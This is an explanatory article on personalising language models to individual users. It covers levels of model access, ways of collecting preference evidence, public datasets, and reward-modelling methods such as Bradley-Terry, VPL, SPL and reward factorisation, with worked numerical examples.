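# Personalising a language model to individual preferences, and what closed access prevents

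## What it means to personalise a model, and the four levels of access

Personalising a language model means changing its behaviour to suit one person or one use. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, take in text and produce text in reply. Suppose two people ask the same model to explain how encryption works. One is about to walk into a meeting and wants two sentences, while the other is studying for an exam and wants a page with examples. No single answer will suit both, however accurate it is. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) describes a similar case and adds that some readers prefer formal notation while others prefer an analogy.

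The differences can go well beyond length. In *A Survey on Personalized Alignment*, Guan, Wu and colleagues (2025) imagine a bioethicist and a member of the public who both ask for a view on genetic editing. The bioethicist's ideal answer includes efficacy figures, a caveat about off-target effects and a warning about changes to the human germline. The answer for the public compares DNA to a recipe and gene editing to an eraser, and mentions that doctors are still testing, but leaves out the germline question. A change of reader can therefore alter an answer's content as well as its style, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts both as matters for personalisation.

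### A person, a use case, and what falls outside

Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models*, write the definition as a formula:

y = argmax P(y | q, Cᵤ)

Here q is the request, u is the user, Cᵤ is the personal data the system holds about that user, and y is the most probable answer given q and Cᵤ. Without Cᵤ, the formula describes the generic model, as its developer ships it. The personal data may include attributes such as age and occupation, earlier conversations, reviews or documents the user wrote, and ratings the user gave. The user history consists of the user's past requests, writings, choices and ratings.

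The formula does not specify how the personal data reach the model. They may be included as text in the prompt, or the model may already have been trained on them. The formula also does not require that the person like the result, so that must be tested separately.

A use case is one deployment with its own preferences, such as a firm's support desk, and for most purposes it can be treated like a single person. OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6* warns that GPT-6 Astra tends towards detailed, formatted responses and advises developers to specify the style and structure their application needs. A support desk that wants three plain sentences and no tables has a preference in the same sense as the person on the way to a meeting. The desk has the advantage that it can usually write down its preferences and has thousands of old conversations to illustrate them.

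Teaching a model facts or skills differs from personalising it, which matters when another person could reasonably want a different answer. Every customer who asks about refunds wants the refund policy stated correctly, so supplying the policy is not personalisation. The same technique can serve either purpose. Anthropic's *Glossary* describes retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches relevant documents and adds them to the prompt, as a way to give a model current or specialised information. Using it to fetch a person's old emails so that the model copies their tone is personalisation. A user's profession is a borderline case. That a user is a nurse is a fact, but only that user's answers should change because of it, and Liu and colleagues count such attributes as personal data. They exclude role-play, in which a model imitates a character, because the character's traits need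 not match the user's preferences.

This distinction affects which evidence is relevant. For example, an experiment showing that a model needs further training to learn an obscure programming language is weak evidence that it needs further training to be brief.

### What a model computes, and how developers train it

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic says a token for Claude averages about 3.5 English characters. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. An answer takes a few hundred of these steps, and the same prompt can produce different answers because of the randomness.

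Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of a whole text. Because the product soon becomes tiny, people work with logarithms and add:

log P(y | x) = log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + log P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …

where x is the prompt and y₁, y₂, y₃ are the tokens of the answer. If three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the three-token answer has probability 0.09 and log-probability of about −2.4. To score a text is to compute this sum for it, whoever wrote it. Many personalisation methods depend on scoring, because it shows whether the model already favours the kind of answer the person likes.

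The model calculates the probabilities using its weights, billions of learned numbers that stay the same from one input to the next. The intermediate results, which differ with every input, are called activations. To train the model, the developer chooses a loss, a number that is high when the model does badly. Training software computes the gradient of the loss, which measures how much a slight change in each weight would change the loss. It then adjusts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process.

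Developers begin with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. They then fine-tune the model by training its weights further on new data, partly to teach it what people like. Anthropic's *Notice On Model Training* (2024) describes how the model generates several responses to a prompt and human reviewers evaluate them for qualities such as helpfulness, safety and accuracy. Developers usually record these judgments as preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt and a mark showing which one the reviewer prefers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer uses many pairs to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score meant to predict how much people would like it, and then fine-tunes the language model to produce answers that score well.

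The reviewers' judgements all go into one pool. Gârbacea points out that a few thousand people may supply the preferences for a model that billions use, and that if 60% of those people like directness and 40% like careful caveats, training favours directness for everybody. Personalisation keeps much of the same training process, but the question changes from which response is better on average to which is better for a specific user, as *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) puts it.

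### Four levels of access

The developer does the pooled training. How others can adapt the model afterwards depends on how much of it they can access.

Papers use the common terms for levels of access inconsistently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) takes three terms from security and software testing. Black-box access means sending inputs and seeing outputs, grey-box access adds some internal information, and white-box access opens everything, including the ability to fine-tune. But *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) puts fine-tuning on one's own data under grey-box access. *BBox-Adapter* (2024) reserves "grey-box" for methods that use output probabilities, while *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls*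 (2025) applies "black-box" to a model that returns some of those probabilities. Readers should therefore check which output probabilities, if any, a "black-box" personalisation method needs. It is clearer to describe access by what the user gets.

Anyone can download **the weights** of an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and inspect every number in the calculation. They can compute gradients for any loss, read and change the activations during the calculation, and measure the probability the model assigns to any text, including emails written by the person it is being personalised for.

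**A provider's fine-tuning service.** The developer of a closed model does not release its weights, so customers can use the model only through the developer's service. Some providers let customers submit training examples. The provider computes the gradients on its own machines and gives the customer a tuned model to call. The customer never sees the gradients and must use the training objectives on offer. Charnock and colleagues class writing one's own loss function as a deeper form of access than supplying data. A provider can also withdraw the service. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026, and existing customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027.

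**Token log-probabilities.** At this level, the provider returns the text with the log-probability of each token and usually those of a few likely alternatives, typically the top five according to *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls*. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for its programming interface, describes the option as covering output tokens only. A customer can therefore see how probable the model's own answer was, but cannot submit an email the person wrote and get its score. Newer models may not return log-probabilities at all. OpenAI tells developers to remove requests for them whenever a GPT-6 model is set to reason before answering, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no setting that turns reasoning off.

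With **text-only access**, the customer sends a prompt and receives only text. The customer can still estimate token probabilities by sampling. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) describes giving the model the same context m times, counting how often a particular token comes next, and dividing by m. The estimate is poor for rare tokens. With 100 samples, a token whose true probability is 1% fails to appear about 37% of the time, and since the logarithm of zero is undefined, one missing token prevents the whole text from being scored. The method is also expensive, because scoring a 200-token email at 100 samples per token takes 20,000 requests, and it works only if the service allows a text to be continued from any given point.

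The levels differ as follows in the operations they permit.

| Access | Compute gradients | Score a given text | Read activations | Sample answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning service | Only the provider does | Not from tuning alone | No | Yes, from the tuned model |
| Token log-probabilities | No | Only if the service covers supplied text | No | Yes, with probabilities |
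| Text only | No | Rough estimates at best | No | Yes |

The four levels of access can be only partly ranked. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) ranks weights above log-probabilities, since anyone with the weights can compute the log-probabilities, and ranks log-probabilities above text alone. A fine-tuning service has no obvious place in this ranking, because it lets customers change the model rather than see its log-probabilities. A customer may have either kind of access without the other.

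### Which kinds of personalisation need more than text

For someone who wants to use a closed model, the practical question is which kinds of personalisation need more than text, and how much is lost without them. The main approaches make different demands:

- Training changes the weights, or a small set of extra weights called an adapter, to fit the person's preference pairs or writings, and it needs the weights or a fine-tuning service.
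- Steering leaves the weights fixed and shifts the activations or the next-token probabilities while the model generates its answer, so it needs the weights or, for some methods, control over the probabilities.
- Prompting puts a profile, meaning a short text that summarises the person's preferences, or selected pieces of the user history in front of the request, and text-only access is enough.
- Local scoring samples several answers from the closed model and keeps the one that a separate scorer rates highest (best-of-N), which takes only text from the closed model, although the scorer itself must be a model the user can train or instruct.

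Zhuang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *HYDRA*, a method for personalising closed models, suggest that adding text to a prompt may personalise less effectively than training parameters for each user. Gârbacea gives two reasons. A long history has to be summarised to fit in the prompt, which loses detail, and a prompt can guide surface behaviour more easily than it can change how the model reasons. Longer context windows, which let a model take in more text at once, weaken the first reason, as Gârbacea recognises. The second applies to some preferences much more than others. On this argument, a prompt should handle brevity, tone and layout, which are surface behaviour, but it would be harder for a prompt to make the model weigh risks as a cautious investor would.

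According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, training needs a lot of data from each user, risks overfitting to that data, and takes more computation than prompting. Anyone whose preferred model is closed and has no fine-tuning service also has to switch models to train one, and any gain from personalisation has to outweigh what they lose by switching. In 2024 Zhuang and colleagues observed that models open to training, such as LLaMA-2, tended to be less capable than closed ones such as GPT-3.5, though both of these models are now long out of date.

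*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, late 2026) tests several of these approaches on one task. Poole and Jahanbakhsh built 1,501 scenarios in which values conflict and took 152 people's value profiles from a nationally representative survey. For each request, they selected the relevant values, then applied targeted prompting, activation steering, or adapter training with direct preference optimisation, which fine-tunes a model directly on preference pairs. The targeted methods did better than putting the person's full profile in the prompt. Poole and Jahanbakhsh attribute the gain to the focus on relevant values, which a prompt can also have. So if a trained model beats a prompt containing the person's full profile, the cause may be the poor prompt, and a fair comparison would use a carefully written one.

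## Collecting evidence of what a person prefers

Every method of personalisation starts from evidence about the person, and collecting it takes no special access to the model. Text-only access is enough to sample two answers from a closed model and ask the person to choose between them. The rest of the evidence comes from what the person says and does.

### Pairs, ratings, edits, wishes and history

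A preference pair is quick to give, but it shows only which answer the person prefers, not whether either is good. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* that scores of 100 and 50 would explain a choice as well as scores of 50 and 0.

A person's choice also depends on the answers offered. If one is plainly worse, nearly everyone rejects it, so the choice is no evidence of individual preference. Length can affect choices too. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people from 52 countries compare four models without knowing which was which. Each extra 100 characters in a model's first answer multiplied the odds that people chose that model by 1.57. Someone who keeps picking the longer answer may want detail or may just share a common bias toward longer answers, so it helps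 to show pairs of similar length.

Ratings on a scale also record how strongly a person feels, so one can convert them into pairwise choices but can't recover them from those choices. However, ratings take more thought, and one person's 70 may be another's 50. They are also noisy. PRISM-X participants rated and ranked the same four conversations in one sitting, and their top-rated model was their top-ranked one only 68.8% of the time, where chance would give 25%. Mood may add noise from one day to the next. A simple way to check consistency is to show the person a few old pairs again a week later.

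Collecting edits takes no extra effort from a person who would have fixed the draft anyway. The draft and the edited version form a preference pair, and the changes show which words the person objected to. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) notes that writing and coding assistants already collect such edits in their logs. But people also edit for reasons other than taste, such as to correct a date. *Actionable Feedback* (2026), which deals with clinical notes, warns against assuming that every edit by a clinician is a suitable example to learn from.

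Text that a person leaves unedited is even weaker evidence of what they prefer. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave people answers that broke a requirement listed on the same screen, such as a deadline for installing a lock. Those who received the answer directly accepted 39% of them unchanged.

Stated wishes take a few minutes to write and can cover situations that have not yet come up. They also seem to last, since 92% of PRISM-X participants who saw what they had written two years earlier about how an AI should behave agreed that it still reflected their preferences. But wishes are an uncertain guide to choices. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, asked people how much they valued qualities such as creativity, and later asked how much each quality had mattered when they chose an answer. The two ratings correlated only weakly,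 though the topics and the task design may partly explain this. Many wishes are also too common to help much in telling people apart. Average importance scores for factuality, fluency and helpfulness all fell between 86 and 89 out of 100.

User history already exists, so collecting it takes no effort from the person, and it shows what they do in practice. But what people write may differ from what they like to read, and their past choices were limited to the options they had. Behaviour can also differ from stated preferences. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues recorded which model people spoke to first and how much they typed to each, but these signals identified the person's declared favourite only about 30–39% of the time. Using history also raises privacy questions, and people are less comfortable with it than with being asked directly. Participants gave methods that ask for preferences openly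 an average acceptability of 74 out of 100, against 53 for methods that infer them from sources such as chat history or demographics.

### A new user, and what to ask next

A new user has no history and will answer only a few questions. Researchers call this the cold-start problem. Active questioning addresses this by asking the questions whose answers are likely to reveal the most.

Suppose a system believes that a new user is equally likely to be one of two types, "brief" or "thorough". Entropy, written H, measures its uncertainty in bits. It is 1 bit when the two types are equally likely and 0 when the system is certain. The expected gain from a question is

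gain = H(type) − Σ P(answer) × H(type | answer)

that is, the uncertainty now minus the average uncertainty left after the answer. The system could show any of three pairs of answers about encryption:

| Pair | "Brief" users who pick the first | "Thorough" users who pick the first | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sentences, or a page with examples | 90% | 10% | 0.53 bits |
| A padlock analogy, or a sealed-letter analogy | 50% | 50% | 0 |
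| A correct answer, or a wrong one | 99% | 99% | 0 |

The first pair is the one to show. If the user picks the two sentences, the probability that they are "brief" rises from 50% to 90%, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. Picking the page leaves the same amount, so the gain is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. The answer to the analogy pair is just as hard to predict, but it would not help distinguish the types. Noise makes every question less valuable. If users followed their type only 70% of the time, the first pair would yield 0.12 bits.

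Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, apply the same idea to many preferences at once. Their method, CAPE, first learns from other people's complete profiles which preferences tend to go together. In one example, two users rate how much they want a conversational tone. CAPE next asks the one who wants it about humour and the one who rejects it about formal definitions. After five questions, it has found all three of each user's preferences. A model trained by reinforcement learning asks both users the same five questions and finds one of the first user's preferences and none of the second's.

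Bose and colleagues tested CAPE on medical, mathematical, social and common-sense problems, with 50 simulated users for each problem. On their scale, 0 is a generic answer and 100 is an answer written with the user's full profile. CAPE scored between 77 and 87 after five questions. A baseline that asked nothing and assumed each user had average preferences scored between 72 and 82, so the five questions added only four to six points. Choosing questions adaptively rather than at random reduced the number needed by about one. Poddar and colleagues report that adaptive choice halved the number of questions, but in simulated robot and navigation tasks.

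Most of the benefit in CAPE thus comes from knowing other people's preferences, and a new service may not have that data. In *Agentic-Priors*, Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026) instead ask a language model to guess a new user's trade-offs, such as how much money they would give up to save time. On seven datasets of human choices, these guesses predicted a new user's choices 5 to 40 percentage points more accurately than a starting point with no information. They were about as useful as a survey of 6 to 40 people, so they matter mainly for a service's first users.

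Once a system has a model of how people's preferences differ, it can predict a new person's preferences from a few answers. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), five answers from a new simulated user were enough to predict that user's preferences better than a standard reward model did. In a separate test, real people preferred the personalised responses to GPT-4o's default ones 67% of the time.

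### PRISM, LaMP and PersonalLLM

Researchers who lack users of their own often work with one of three public datasets, which differ in what they count as evidence.

PRISM contains ratings by real people. Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 participants from 75 countries in late 2023, including samples meant to represent the UK and the US. The participants filled in a survey about themselves and their wishes, then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and gave 68,371 ratings on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The task took 70 minutes on average and paid £9 an hour, which comes to £10.50 a person, or about 23p a rating including the survey. All the participants used English and worked through an online recruitment platform, and the sample leans towards white, Western and educated people. The models were told to stay within 50 words, so the ratings are of little use for learning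 who likes long answers. Because participants chose their own topics, few judged the same prompt.

Salemi, Mysore and colleagues (2023), in *LaMP*, use things that people had already written or chosen. Each example consists of an input, the output that the person really produced, and the rest of that person's history. There are seven tasks:

| Task | Source of the histories | Metric |
|---|---|---|
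| Pick which of two papers an author cited | Academic papers | Accuracy |
| Choose one of 15 tags for a film | MovieLens | Accuracy, F1 |
| Predict a review's star rating from its text | Amazon reviews | MAE, RMSE |
| Write a news headline | HuffPost articles | ROUGE-1, ROUGE-L |
| Write a paper's title from its abstract | Academic papers | ROUGE-1, ROUGE-L |
| Write an email's subject line | A private email collection | ROUGE-1, ROUGE-L |
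| Rewrite a paraphrased tweet in its author's style | Sentiment140 tweets | ROUGE-1, ROUGE-L |

F1 combines the share of a model's tags that are right with the share of the right tags it finds. MAE is the average error in stars, and RMSE gives large errors more weight. ROUGE measures how much the model's wording overlaps with what the person wrote, using either single words (ROUGE-1) or the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts (ROUGE-L).

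LaMP has one version that tests on new users, with about 71,000 training examples, and another that tests on later items from users the model has already seen. In the first version, the average user history ranges from 18 tweets to 287 news articles, depending on the task. Some tasks include only prolific people, such as authors with at least 50 papers or customers with at least 100 reviews, so results may not carry over to people with short histories. The email task is also hard to repeat because the emails are not public, and *Reasoning Meets Personalization* (2025) omits it for that reason.

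A bigger weakness is that LaMP rewards imitation. A model scores well for reproducing the journalist's headline, even if the journalist would have preferred another, and scores badly for a good headline in different words. LaMP's outputs are also short. *LaMP-QA* (Salemi and Zamani, 2025) extends the approach to long answers and reports that personal context improves results by up to 39%.

PersonalLLM has no human users. Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024), in *PersonalLLM*, took 10,402 open-ended prompts and collected eight answers to each from strong models, so that the choice would depend on taste more than on quality. They scored every answer with ten existing reward models and built each simulated user as a weighted mix of them:

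score for user i = wᵢ₁ × RM₁ + wᵢ₂ × RM₂ + … + wᵢ₁₀ × RM₁₀

where RM₁ to RM₁₀ are the reward models' scores for an answer. Drawing new weights at random creates a new user, so researchers can make thousands of them almost for free. These users disagree more than those created by the common method of telling a model to judge as, say, a retired teacher. The most popular answer won a majority of the simulated users on only about half of the prompts, against nearly 90% with the common method. Zollo and colleagues do not present their users as faithful copies of people. The users have no moods and never contradict themselves, and their tastes can only be blends of what ten reward models already measure.

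Newer datasets are much larger. Li, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *From 1,000,000 Users to Every User*, offer 1.3 million personalised preference examples.

### What simulated users can establish

With simulated users, researchers know the true preferences exactly, so they can check whether a method recovers them and repeat the test as often as they like. A method that fails with a perfectly consistent simulated user is unlikely to work with a real person, but success in simulation doesn't guarantee that it will.

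In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o play each participant, using the person's demographics and self-description. The simulation worked well on average, and its overall scores for the four models correlated with the human ones at 0.98 or higher, but it was much worse at predicting individuals. GPT-4o picked a person's favourite model 40% of the time when it read that person's actual conversations, and 32% when it held its own. Chance is 25%, and the people's own consistency was 69%.

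The simulated users also tended to favour the model listed first. When they held their own conversations, they ranked it best in 45% of trials and the last model best in 7%, while real people showed little preference for any position. GPT-4o is an old model and the role-play instructions were simple, so better simulators may narrow the gap between simulated and real users. Until someone shows that they do, simulated users are good enough for debugging a method or discarding weak ones, but a claim that a particular person will like the result has to be tested on that person.

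### Finding out through conversation

A language model can ask about preferences in ordinary conversation. *PrefDisco* (2025) tested 21 leading models on ten tasks, and 29% of the attempts to personalise an answer fitted the user's preferences worse than a generic answer did. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) found that models could generally uncover hidden preferences, but their success varied widely across its three tasks. GPT-4o played both the user and the judge in those tasks, so the results are weak evidence of how real people would respond.

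Training can improve the questions a model asks about a user's preferences. Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025), in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, start from a complete user profile, remove the answers one at a time, and train a model to ask the questions that would restore them. Wu, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Individual Preferences via Interaction*, train a model to infer preferences that the user never states. They created 3,310 personas and more than 3,000 conversations for training, and tested the trained model on 100 cases.

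The model also needs a way to decide when to stop asking questions. In *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026), it continues until it judges that it has enough information or reaches its question limit, then writes a numbered list of rules. One participant in the user study answered questions about drinks with "Cold, always" and "Healthier when possible". Writing the rules down lets the person read and correct them.

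However, asking people questions can make them less careful. Zheng and colleagues ran their experiment with 180 people on everyday decisions such as buying a car or renting a flat. Half answered two questions about their preferences before they saw the assistant's answer. They were more satisfied and felt better understood than the others, but they spent less time reviewing each answer (55 seconds against 81) and accepted more of the faulty answers unchanged (52% against 39%). They were also more likely to accept a faulty answer if the fault lay in a part of the decision they had been asked about (60%) than elsewhere (43%).

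Some of this extra acceptance may be reasonable, because the answers did follow the preferences people had just given. But the extra acceptance makes satisfaction after a round of questions poor evidence that the answer is right. Someone who collects ratings this way should also check the answers against each person's stated requirements.

### Evidence for a use case

The customers, staff and manager of a support desk may want different things, so the firm has to decide whose preferences count before it collects any. Kirk and colleagues used PRISM to estimate how much this choice matters. They drew random groups of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people, let each group choose the model it rated highest on average, and measured how well that model suited everyone. Smaller groups were more likely to choose a worse model. Groups drawn from only one part of the population, such as men, tended to choose models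 that suited other people less well.

An average across the population can hide that some groups are worse off. In the US sample, groups of 100 white people chose models that suited the population as a whole slightly better than representative groups did, yet non-white people were worse off. Even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a person's favourite among the four they saw. A firm that asks ten people from one office to choose a model therefore risks choosing one that doesn't suit its customers, particularly if they differ from its staff.

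How to handle disagreement depends on what people disagree about. When a question has a right answer, such as whether a reply follows the refund policy, two people can judge the same replies separately and then discuss any disagreements. Zheng and colleagues sorted 254 written requests by type this way. Their two coders agreed completely on 94% and settled the rest by discussion.

Discussion may not settle a difference in taste, and pooling the ratings favours the majority, as it does in a generic model. The firm can let whoever is responsible for the desk decide, or set up separate versions for different groups of customers. It can see such a disagreement only if it has recorded who gave each rating.

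## Learning a model of one person's preferences

A reward model trained on a record of who chose which answer can predict what a particular person will like. Most methods start from a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

### The Bradley-Terry formula and the averaging problem

The Bradley-Terry formula gives every answer a score, or reward, r. The probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

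P(A preferred to B | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, A) − r(x, B))))

where x is the prompt. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. In a reward model, a neural network computes r from the text of the prompt and the answer. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, so the loss for each preference pair is

loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected | x)

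The loss is 0.13 if the network scores the chosen answer 2 points above the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores the chosen answer 2 points below. The formula allows for people sometimes picking the answer with the lower score, but it assumes that everybody shares the same scores.

Suppose 60% of people always prefer a brief answer and 40% always prefer a detailed one. The loss is lowest when the predicted probability matches the observed share, which requires a reward gap between the two answers of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The gap would be the same if every person were nearly indifferent and picked the brief answer 60% of the time. Training can distinguish these two populations only if the data include who made each choice.

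Fine-tuning then magnifies the small gap. Alongside the reward, developers usually apply a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With penalty strength β, the best trade-off is

P(y | x) ∝ P₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

where P₀ is the starting model's probability for answer y. If the starting model gives brief and detailed answers equally often and β is 0.1, the odds in favour of a brief answer become exp(0.405/0.1), or about 58 to 1. The tuned model is therefore brief about 98% of the time, and the 40% who wanted detail almost never get it.

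A stronger penalty does not solve the problem. With β at 1, the model gives brief answers 60% of the time, which matches the share of people who prefer them, but the kind of answer each person gets is random. People would get the kind they prefer only 52% of the time, compared with about 60% when β is 0.1. Doing better than 60% requires information about who is asking.

Averaging can even produce a result that suits nobody. Poddar and colleagues simulated users who wanted an agent in a maze to go to different places, and an agent trained on the averaged reward went somewhere none of them wanted.

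*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* notes that a reward model typically needs thousands of comparisons. A separate model trained only on one person's choices would need all of them from that person. Researchers reduce the number needed from each person by also using other people's choices. They infer a hidden vector for each user, give each user their own weights on a set of shared rewards, or sort users into groups.

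### Inferring a hidden user vector

Variational preference learning (VPL), the method that Poddar and colleagues propose, represents each person by a short list of numbers, z, called the user vector. The reward becomes r(x, y, z), so the same answer can score well for one person and badly for another. Nobody decides in advance what the numbers mean. VPL computes a reward in three steps:

1. A language model converts each of the user's labelled pairs into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the text.
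2. A second network, the encoder, reads the whole set of pairs and outputs a mean and a variance for z, which describe a range of plausible vectors.
3. Software samples a vector from that range and passes it, with the embedding of a new answer, to a reward network that outputs the score.

The encoder and the reward network train together. Averaged over users, training maximises

E[log P(chosen preferred to rejected | x, z)] − λ × KL(q(z | the user's pairs) ‖ p(z))

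The first term is the Bradley-Terry log-probability of the user's choices, calculated with that user's vector. In the second term, q is the encoder's distribution over vectors and p is a standard normal distribution that is the same for every user. The KL divergence measures how far q departs from p, and penalising it with strength λ discourages the encoder from memorising the quirks of a few pairs. The model needs no further training for a new user, because the encoder can output a distribution for z from their choices.

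To test VPL, Poddar and colleagues simulated two types of user, one that judged answers only on helpfulness and one that judged them only on honesty. They kept only the pairs of answers on which the two types disagreed. With GPT-2, a small and very old model, VPL predicted 74.75% of choices correctly, against 49.84% for a shared reward model. With the larger Llama 2 7B, the figures were 76.41% and 47.17%. A shared model can hardly beat chance on such pairs, so the test shows that VPL can recognise a user's type from a few answers, but not how much it would help real people, who agree about many answers. With four types of user, VPL's lead shrank to 8 points (61.49% against 53.48%).

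VPL's rewards may also have very different scales for different users, because a choice between two answers shows which one the user prefers, but not by how much. This is a problem when training a single language model on all the rewards. Poddar and colleagues therefore replace the raw reward with the average probability that the answer would beat other answers in the data, which always lies between 0 and 1. Anyone who only wants to rank answers for one person can skip this step, because it doesn't change their order.

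### When the scorer ignores the user vector

VPL can fail without any obvious sign. Kim and Kim (2026) found in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the encoder may give every user the same range of vectors, while the reward network ignores z. VPL then becomes a single reward model shared by all users, and its extra parts do nothing. This failure, called posterior collapse, was already known in other models with a hidden vector, but nobody had reported it in preference learning.

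Kim and Kim suggest two causes. First, preference data are noisy and hard to compress, so z may carry little useful information early in training, and the reward network learns to predict without it. Second, the reward network also receives the full prompt and answer, which are enough to predict many choices. Once z no longer helps prediction, the encoder can reduce the penalty to zero by outputting the standard bell curve for everybody.

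The swapped-choices test can detect the problem. It swaps the chosen and rejected answers in each of a user's pairs, which creates an imaginary user with exactly the opposite tastes, and then runs both sets of pairs through the encoder. A collapsed encoder gives the same output for both users. In a working encoder, the mean of z changes sign while the variance stays about the same, so a mean of (0.8, −0.3) becomes roughly (−0.8, 0.3). On a simple dataset about favourite pets, an encoder built on Llama 3.2 3B passed the test and one built on the larger Llama 3.1 8B failed. A second check replaces z with random noise; if the predictions get no worse, the scorer was not using z.

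Kim and Kim also propose a repair, swap-guided preference learning (SPL), which builds the swap into training. It makes three changes to VPL:

- An extra loss term pushes the means for the real user and the swapped user in opposite directions and keeps their variances alike.
- A series of transformations gives the range of vectors a more flexible shape than a bell curve. The part of the encoder's output that reverses under a swap controls only the shifts, and the part that stays the same controls only the scaling, which helps to preserve the mirror pattern.
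- The reward network gives z more influence when it carries a clear signal about the user and less when it does not.

When Kim and Kim simulated four types of user, VPL collapsed in all six combinations of model size and penalty strength they tried. It correctly predicted about 57% of choices, no better than a shared reward model, while SPL correctly predicted about 62%. SPL added less than 2% to training time.

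With two types, SPL gained only about 1 point. At VPL's best penalty strength, its vectors had not collapsed, but with the smaller model it predicted 62.4% of choices, against 62.3% for the shared model. User vectors can therefore differ between people without improving predictions. A scorer must pass the swap test and also predict choices it did not see in training better than a shared model does.

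The shared model's 62% is also well above the 50% that Poddar and colleagues reported for two types, so the two papers' scores are not directly comparable.

### A weighted sum of shared rewards

Reward factorisation assumes that people care about the same few qualities and differ in how much weight they give each one. The reward for user u is

r_u(x, y) = w_u1 × φ₁(x, y) + w_u2 × φ₂(x, y) + … + w_uK × φ_K(x, y)

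Each φ is a shared reward that scores an answer on one quality, and each w is the weight this user gives that reward. Training on many people's choices fits the shared rewards and everyone's weights together. For a new person, the shared rewards stay fixed, so only that person's K weights need to be fitted.

Suppose there are two shared rewards, one for brevity and one for examples, and a new user makes six choices. In three of them, the answers differ by one point of brevity and nothing else, and the user picks the briefer answer every time. In the other three, the answers differ by one point for examples, and the user picks the one with more examples twice. Finding the weights is now an ordinary logistic regression. It needs a penalty on large weights, because three choices out of three would otherwise push the weight for brevity towards infinity. With a penalty of half the sum of the squared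 weights, the result is 0.88 for brevity and 0.29 for examples. These two numbers are enough to score answers that the user has never seen:

| Answer | Brevity | Examples | Reward for this user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sentences, no examples | 2 | 0 | 1.76 |
| A paragraph with two examples | 1 | 2 | 1.46 |
| A page with three examples | 0 | 3 | 0.87 |

By the Bradley-Terry formula, the user should choose the two sentences over the page 71% of the time and over the paragraph 57% of the time. Six choices are enough to produce a ranking, but we can't be very confident in it.

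In practice, the shared rewards come without names. PReF, the method in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, arranges the choices in a grid with a row for each user and a column for each pair. It finds the main patterns in the grid with singular value decomposition and starts training from them. Without this starting point, results varied much more between training runs. The researchers asked GPT-4 to describe the shared rewards PReF found in simulated data. Its labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", and they closely matched the traits the researchers had given their simulated users.

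*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses an existing open reward model, which turns each answer into 4,096 numbers, and trains only a linear map from those numbers to the shared rewards. It also requires each user's weights to be zero or more and to add up to 1, whereas PReF allows negative weights.

LoRe's best evidence comes from PRISM, which contains ratings by real people. With fewer than four training examples per person on average, LoRe predicted 71.0% of the remaining choices, compared with 62.5% for a shared reward model trained on the same data and 61.4% for VPL. On summaries of Reddit posts, LoRe's lead over the shared model was much smaller, at 66.5% to 63.7%, although Bose and colleagues had at least 50 choices from each of the 40 raters. On PersonalLLM, with its most varied users, LoRe scored 93.8% against 86.4%. But PersonalLLM's users are simulated as weighted sums of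 ten reward models, which is the structure LoRe assumes, so the high score is weak evidence of how well LoRe would predict real people's choices.

PReF needed about 25 times fewer choices from each user than a separate reward model for each user to reach the same accuracy. In a comparison on simulated users, responses personalised with PReF and with VPL beat unpersonalised ones about equally often after five choices from a new user (77% and 78%). After 20 choices, PReF's rate had risen to 85% and VPL's to 80%. Fifteen pairs selected by PReF were as informative as more than 40 random ones.

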